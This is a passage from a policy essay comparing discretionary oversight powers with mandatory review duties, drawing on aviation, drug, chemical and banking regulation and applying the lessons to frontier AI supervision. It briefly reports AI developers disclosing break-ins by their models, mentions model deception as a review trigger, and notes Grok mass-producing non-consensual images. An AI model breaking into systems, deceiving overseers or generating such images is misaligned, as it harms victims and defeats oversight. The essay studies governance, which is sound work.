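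That number, which the House committee treated as damning, was an estimate for a fleet of about 4,800 planes flying for decades. It works out at roughly one crash every two or three years. Fewer than 400 planes were in service at the time, so an official could reasonably have calculated that a crash in the next few months was unlikely, especially with pilots forewarned. But this depended on pilots recognising the fault quickly, and the Ethiopian crew lost control within six minutes of take-off even though they had received the warning.

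China grounded the MAX the day after that second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March, three days after the crash, when it said that new evidence linked the two accidents. Of the FAA's decisions about the MAX, leaving it flying after the Lion Air crash comes closest to knowing non-use. That decision looks more like a bad estimate than giving in to Boeing, but if the FAA had been required to explain publicly why it was not grounding the plane, it would have had to disclose that estimate.

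### Choices that became duties

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but made several of the choices around it compulsory:

- The FAA may not delegate the review of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
- A manufacturer must disclose safety-critical information, including the details of any system that moves the flight controls without direct input from the pilot.
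- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf at a large manufacturer, and managers may not interfere with them.
- The FAA must set up a team of specialists from several fields when a company applies to certify a new airliner.

The duty to disclose would have made the most difference to the MAX, because it covers the information the FAA lacked. The limit on delegation applies only after someone judges that a feature is critical, meaning that its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The manufacturer still does much of the analysis behind that judgment, so a company that underestimates a danger could also keep the feature outside the limit.

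Only two years earlier, in October 2018, Congress had passed a law requiring the FAA to delegate fully the functions listed in a manufacturer's approved manual unless the agency found that safety required a limit. The law came weeks before the Lion Air crash, too late to affect the MAX, but it shows that a legislature worried about delay can also use a duty to reduce oversight.

The 2020 law soon came under competitive pressure too. One section barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two further versions of the MAX lacked such a system and were behind schedule, and Boeing warned that it might cancel the larger one. Congress exempted both in December 2022, on condition that Boeing add other safety features. The FAA had no power to waive the deadline, so Boeing needed a public vote in Congress to get the exemption.

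### The cap on production

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel had been missing since the plane left Boeing's factory.

The FAA grounded 171 similar planes the next day. Later that month it capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 planes a month until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. No law required the cap, which cost Boeing heavily and benefited Airbus. The FAA kept it in place for 21 months before raising it to 42 planes a month in October 2025. A few weeks before raising the cap, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual planes, work the agency had taken back in 2019 after the MAX crashes.

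The FAA was thus willing to use strong discretionary powers against a manufacturer in a commercial race, at least after an accident that passengers had filmed. It had scrutinized Boeing much less closely before then. In an audit after the blowout, Boeing failed 33 of the 89 aspects of production that FAA inspectors examined, The New York Times reported. Problems on that scale had probably existed for some time. Michael Whitaker, who then led the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency's approach before the accident had been "too hands off", focusing too much on paperwork and too little on inspection.

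Whitaker's account again points to a lack of information, but this time the FAA could have obtained it without relying on Boeing to disclose it. Its inspectors had access to the factory and the authority to run the same audit a year earlier. Nothing required them to do so, and before the panel came off, few people outside the FAA had any reason to ask why they hadn't.

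## What the cases share, where they differ, and when a duty does better

The table starts with powers a body may use when it chooses, continues with duties that depend on a finding, and ends with duties triggered by a number, a list or a filing.

| Case | Condition | Who determines it | Whom it binds | Required action | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | None | The trustees | Anthropic, once asked | Hold an external review | No request on the public record |
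| OpenAI's safety committee | None | The committee | OpenAI, once ordered | Halt a release | Unknown, since its proceedings are confidential |
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | The developer, once ordered | Suspend or restrict a model | Not law |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Suspected breach or systemic risk | The Commission | The developer, once asked | Give information and access | Questions within weeks, no announced evaluation after four months |
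| Accelerated drug approval | Failed or missing study | FDA | Nobody | None | No withdrawals by 2009, a few since |
| Delegation on the 737 MAX | None | FAA | Nobody | None | FAA handed over MCAS without a detailed review |
| Anthropic's compulsory review | Highly capable model, heavy redaction | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic | Hold an external review | Apparently never triggered |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Critical capability | OpenAI | OpenAI | Add safeguards during development | OpenAI slowed work before it had made the finding |
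| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Sufficient reason to see a risk | National authority | National authority | Evaluate the system | Too early to judge |
| New York's hiring law | Tool weighs heavily in decisions | The employer | The employer | Get a yearly audit | 18 of 391 employers had posted one |
| Mortgage power of 1994 | Unfair or deceptive practice | Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve | Ban the practice | Broad rules after 14 years |
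| Chemicals before 2016 | Unreasonable risk | EPA | EPA | Restrict the chemical | Five restrictions in 40 years |
| Chemicals since 2016 | Place on the priority list | EPA, with minimum numbers | EPA | Evaluate within about three years | 22 evaluations, mostly late |
| Inspection of auditors | Number of listed clients | Anyone who counts | PCAOB | Inspect every one or three years | Steady inspections, better audits |
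| Prompt corrective action | Capital ratio | The bank's accounts | Bank and regulator | Restrict or close the bank | Action often came too late to prevent losses |
| Drug review deadlines | A company's application | The filing date | FDA | Decide by a target date | Faster decisions, perhaps less careful near the deadline |

Overseers used their optional powers most readily after something public had gone wrong. The FAA capped Boeing's production after a panel blew out in flight, and the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after both disclosed break-ins by their models. EPA's old reviews of new chemicals, each with its own file and deadline, were an exception.

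Duties that depend on a finding often produced little more action than optional powers. In all six rows with such duties, the party that must act on the finding is at least partly the one that makes it. Of these parties, only OpenAI is known to have acted before it was sure.

Where outsiders could see that the condition held, overseers did much more, and their failures were different. EPA ran late, bank supervisors relied on a ratio that fell too late, and FDA reviewers may have hurried.

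The table can't show how much of this is due to the wording, because Congress usually changed other things along with the verb. Researchers also tend to study regulators after a disaster, so agencies that quietly used their discretion well are probably missing from the table.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps to separate the effects of judgment, pressure and staffing. The numbers are invented for illustration.

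Suppose developers plan to release 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. Each dangerous model will cause a loss of 100 units. A warning sign, such as a high score on a standard test, flags 4 of the dangerous models and 19 safe ones. A review costs 2 units and prevents 70 percent of the loss from a dangerous model.

An overseer with a duty to review all 23 flagged models catches the 4 dangerous ones and prevents 4 × 70 = 280 units of loss. The reviews use 23 × 2 = 46 units, so the net gain is 234. A well-informed overseer who is free to choose might review the 4 dangerous models and only 4 of the safe ones, for a net gain of 280 − (8 × 2) = 264. Good judgment is therefore worth 30 units, because it avoids 15 needless reviews at 2 units each.

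Now suppose that pressure from developers makes the second overseer act in only half of those cases. The gain falls from 264 to 132. Because the gain is proportional to the share of warranted cases in which the overseer acts, it exceeds 234, and discretion does better, only when that share is more than about 89 percent.

Staff shortages can reverse the result. Suppose the duty still covers 23 models, but the staff have time for only 10 full reviews and spread that time evenly across all 23. Each review then prevents about 30 percent of the loss instead of 70. The duty yields about 122 − 20 = 102, less than the 132 from the overseer who gives in to pressure half the time.

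The break-even point moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Gain under the duty | Gain under discretion, always used | Share of cases in which discretion must be used to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 234 | 264 | 89% |
| A dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000 | 2,754 | 2,784 | 99% |
| A review costs 10 | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| Staff can do only 10 full reviews | 102 | 264 | 39% |

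When the possible loss is very large, one missed case outweighs many needless reviews, so discretion rarely does better than a duty. Discretion does better, even with a rather timid overseer, when reviews are expensive or staff are few. In this example, the understaffed duty starts to do better than the pressured overseer's discretion once there are enough staff for 13 full reviews.

Discretion also depends on good information. An overseer who picked 8 of the flagged models at random would gain only about 81 units, even without any pressure. The example also assumes that pressure falls equally on all models, but it may be worst for the most capable ones, because they are worth the most to their developers. An overseer who reviewed the 4 safe models and skipped the 4 dangerous ones would lose 8 units and prevent nothing.

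Pressure can weaken mandatory reviews too. If it made each of the 23 reviews half as effective, the duty would yield 94. The staffing result also depends on the assumption that half the work gives half the protection. A brief review might catch the most obvious dangers, which would help the understaffed duty, or it might miss abilities that take weeks to find.

In the example, the well-informed overseer finds one dangerous model for every two reviews, compared with about one in six under the duty. Choosing its own targets therefore makes each review nearly three times as productive. A field experiment in India suggests that an advantage of this size is realistic. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment, in which the researchers worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants. The extra visits,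 which were assigned at random, improved compliance only slightly.

The regulator aimed its own inspections at the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might get ten a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

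This is good evidence that officials can target inspections well. It is weaker evidence about officials who are reluctant to inspect, because this regulator was already using its discretion aggressively. Inspectors also have years to learn about a factory, whereas an AI overseer has to judge a new model every few months.

### The case for discretion

Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by GovAI, that governments should supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. Supervisors could demand inside information and decide for themselves how to respond to it. They could read internal documents, observe meetings, question employees at any level, and delay a release if they found a serious risk.

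Officials with discretion can adapt as the technology changes without waiting for new regulations. They can also focus where the danger looks greatest, and start with informal advice before moving to sanctions. Wills adds that companies have a reason to cooperate if openness earns them lighter treatment. A company that faces the same review whatever it discloses has less reason to volunteer bad news.

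Discretion also makes a rule harder to game. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on loopholes, argues that companies can always game guidance fixed in advance, even if it is tied to hardware. Subprime lenders did this by pricing loans just below the Fed's limits. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, which builds on Wills's work, argues that a supervisor who may ask for anything is the best protection against gaming. It adds that the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, between scheduled checks.

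The cost could be manageable because few companies work at the frontier. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, according to the same essay. At that rate, six AI developers would need 90 to 120 supervisors.

The argument is also weakest in banking. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had broad access and wide discretion, and still acted too slowly. *Dedicated continuous supervision* concedes that discretion worsens regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee. Officials may hope for a better-paid job at a company they supervise or adopt its outlook, and confidentiality makes either hard to detect. The essay lists remedies from Wills, such as moving supervisors to another company at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining one they supervised.

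The discretion Wills proposes would rest on a law that bars developers from certain activities, such as training models above a computing threshold, unless they submit to supervision. The longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, also limits the method to fields where no other form of regulation would work and where the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials so much freedom.

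*From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes that the law set broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and give regulators considerable flexibility in overseeing compliance. It would already allow precise rules on some matters, including what information developers must report. That division makes sense, but the broad principles would be hard to enforce against a passive regulator, as the Utah wilderness case suggests.

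### The case for duties

A duty can change what a company does before any review begins. China opened its audit firms to American inspectors when the alternative was a trading ban that the SEC could not waive. The FDA's threat to withdraw midodrine, which the agency was free to drop, had much less effect. A developer can plan time for a compulsory review, but it may plan to talk the overseer out of an optional one.

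Duties also give officials political cover, as the 90-day rule for closing failing banks did. This cover matters most to junior or isolated officials, who would otherwise take the blame for a delay that proved unnecessary.

Companies also have an interest in equal treatment, which discretion can undermine. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) found more bank failures in American states with more lenient supervision. Federal and state supervisors take turns supervising the same banks on a schedule set by law, so the published version of the paper could compare their ratings. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors.

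The banks and the rules were the same, so the difference in ratings came from the supervisors. The link between leniency and bank failures is less certain, because lenient states may differ in other ways. A duty to examine would not remove the difference in ratings on its own, because both groups were already examining the banks and still judged them differently. More equal results would also require a more precise test or a check on the people applying it.

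### Designs in between

A legislature or company can combine the two approaches, for example by making review the default and letting the overseer waive it with stated reasons. In the worked example, an overseer with good judgment could waive the review of 15 safe models and still gain nearly 264. If an overseer gave in to pressure and waived a review, they would have to sign the decision.

The record has to be substantive. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a developer record each important decision before acting on it, including who made it, who challenged it and whether anyone could still reverse it. The developer would also publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. The same rules would suit an overseer's waivers.

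Waivers can become routine, with the same few sentences copied into each one. If no one can be held accountable for a bad waiver, Rosenbacke and colleagues would call the name on it "decoration". But if officials expected harsh punishment whenever a waived model caused harm, they would stop granting waivers, and an understaffed office would go back to reviewing everything badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, whatever happened later.

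A lighter option is a duty to decide by a fixed date and publish the reasons. The overseer may still do nothing but must say why, which would suit referrals under the FRONTIER Act. Explaining a decision also takes less work than a review. But officials can write vague reasons, and much of the evidence about a frontier model may be secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues sensibly suggest that secrecy may cover a record's content but never its existence. Even a candid explanation leaves a dangerous model on the market if nobody with power over the decision reads it.

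A third design gives someone outside the overseer the right to demand a review, which helps when the overseer is reluctant. But the outsider has to know enough to ask, and job applicants in New York rarely complained about software they had not heard of. A right open to everyone could also flood a small office with complaints, as happened to Europe's data protection authorities, and companies could use it to delay their rivals' products.

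Employees and embedded evaluators are better placed to know when to ask for a review. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. AI companies have not given employees that much power. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, employees can raise concerns about a risk report, but only the Trust can compel a review by requesting one. Anthropic has brought in SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators alongside METR. Giving such groups the right to trigger a formal review would empower people who have seen the evidence, though they might hesitate to use that right against a company that controls their access.

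Fixed review cycles combined with powers to order extra reviews guarantee a minimum of scrutiny and let overseers respond to unexpected events. The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require verifiers' reports at least every six months and extra assessments whenever the Under Secretary orders them. Besides its regular risk reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed.

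Regular cycles are slow compared with AI development. OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release could both have fallen between two half-yearly reports. Fast-moving cases would depend on the optional powers, which overseers might not use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests adding automatic triggers to the cycle, such as evidence of sophisticated deception, a new high-stakes use or a pattern in incident reports.

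The last design is to agree on escalation criteria in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move by a set amount, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the exchanges chose the level "when everyone was calm". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI developers by pairing each measure of risk with a measure of control. For example, if a model scores above a set level on hacking tasks, its containment must reach a matching standard, and development must stop until it does. Developers could do most of the preparation before training ends, which would leave less to argue about close to a launch.

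Criteria can miss dangers that their drafters did not foresee. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied eight criteria of their own to ten AI incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents qualified for full escalation and two for a lesser alert. The other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, qualified for neither.

Existing laws have larger gaps, according to Gomez and colleagues. Most of their triggers apply only after harm has occurred, and they assess incidents one at a time. The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images an hour at its peak, and each image might have looked too minor to report. For continuing harms like these, Gomez and colleagues would use an abnormal change in the rate of harm as the trigger, as banks do with fraud losses.

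Criteria also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives training compute as an example of a measure that stopped tracking what regulators cared about. Its definition of frontier AI covers systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. Somebody still has to choose the tests, and a narrow model with one dangerous ability could score badly on them and fall outside the definition. The overseer could also be allowed to act below the agreed level, but bank supervisors had that freedom before the 2008 crisis and often did not use it.
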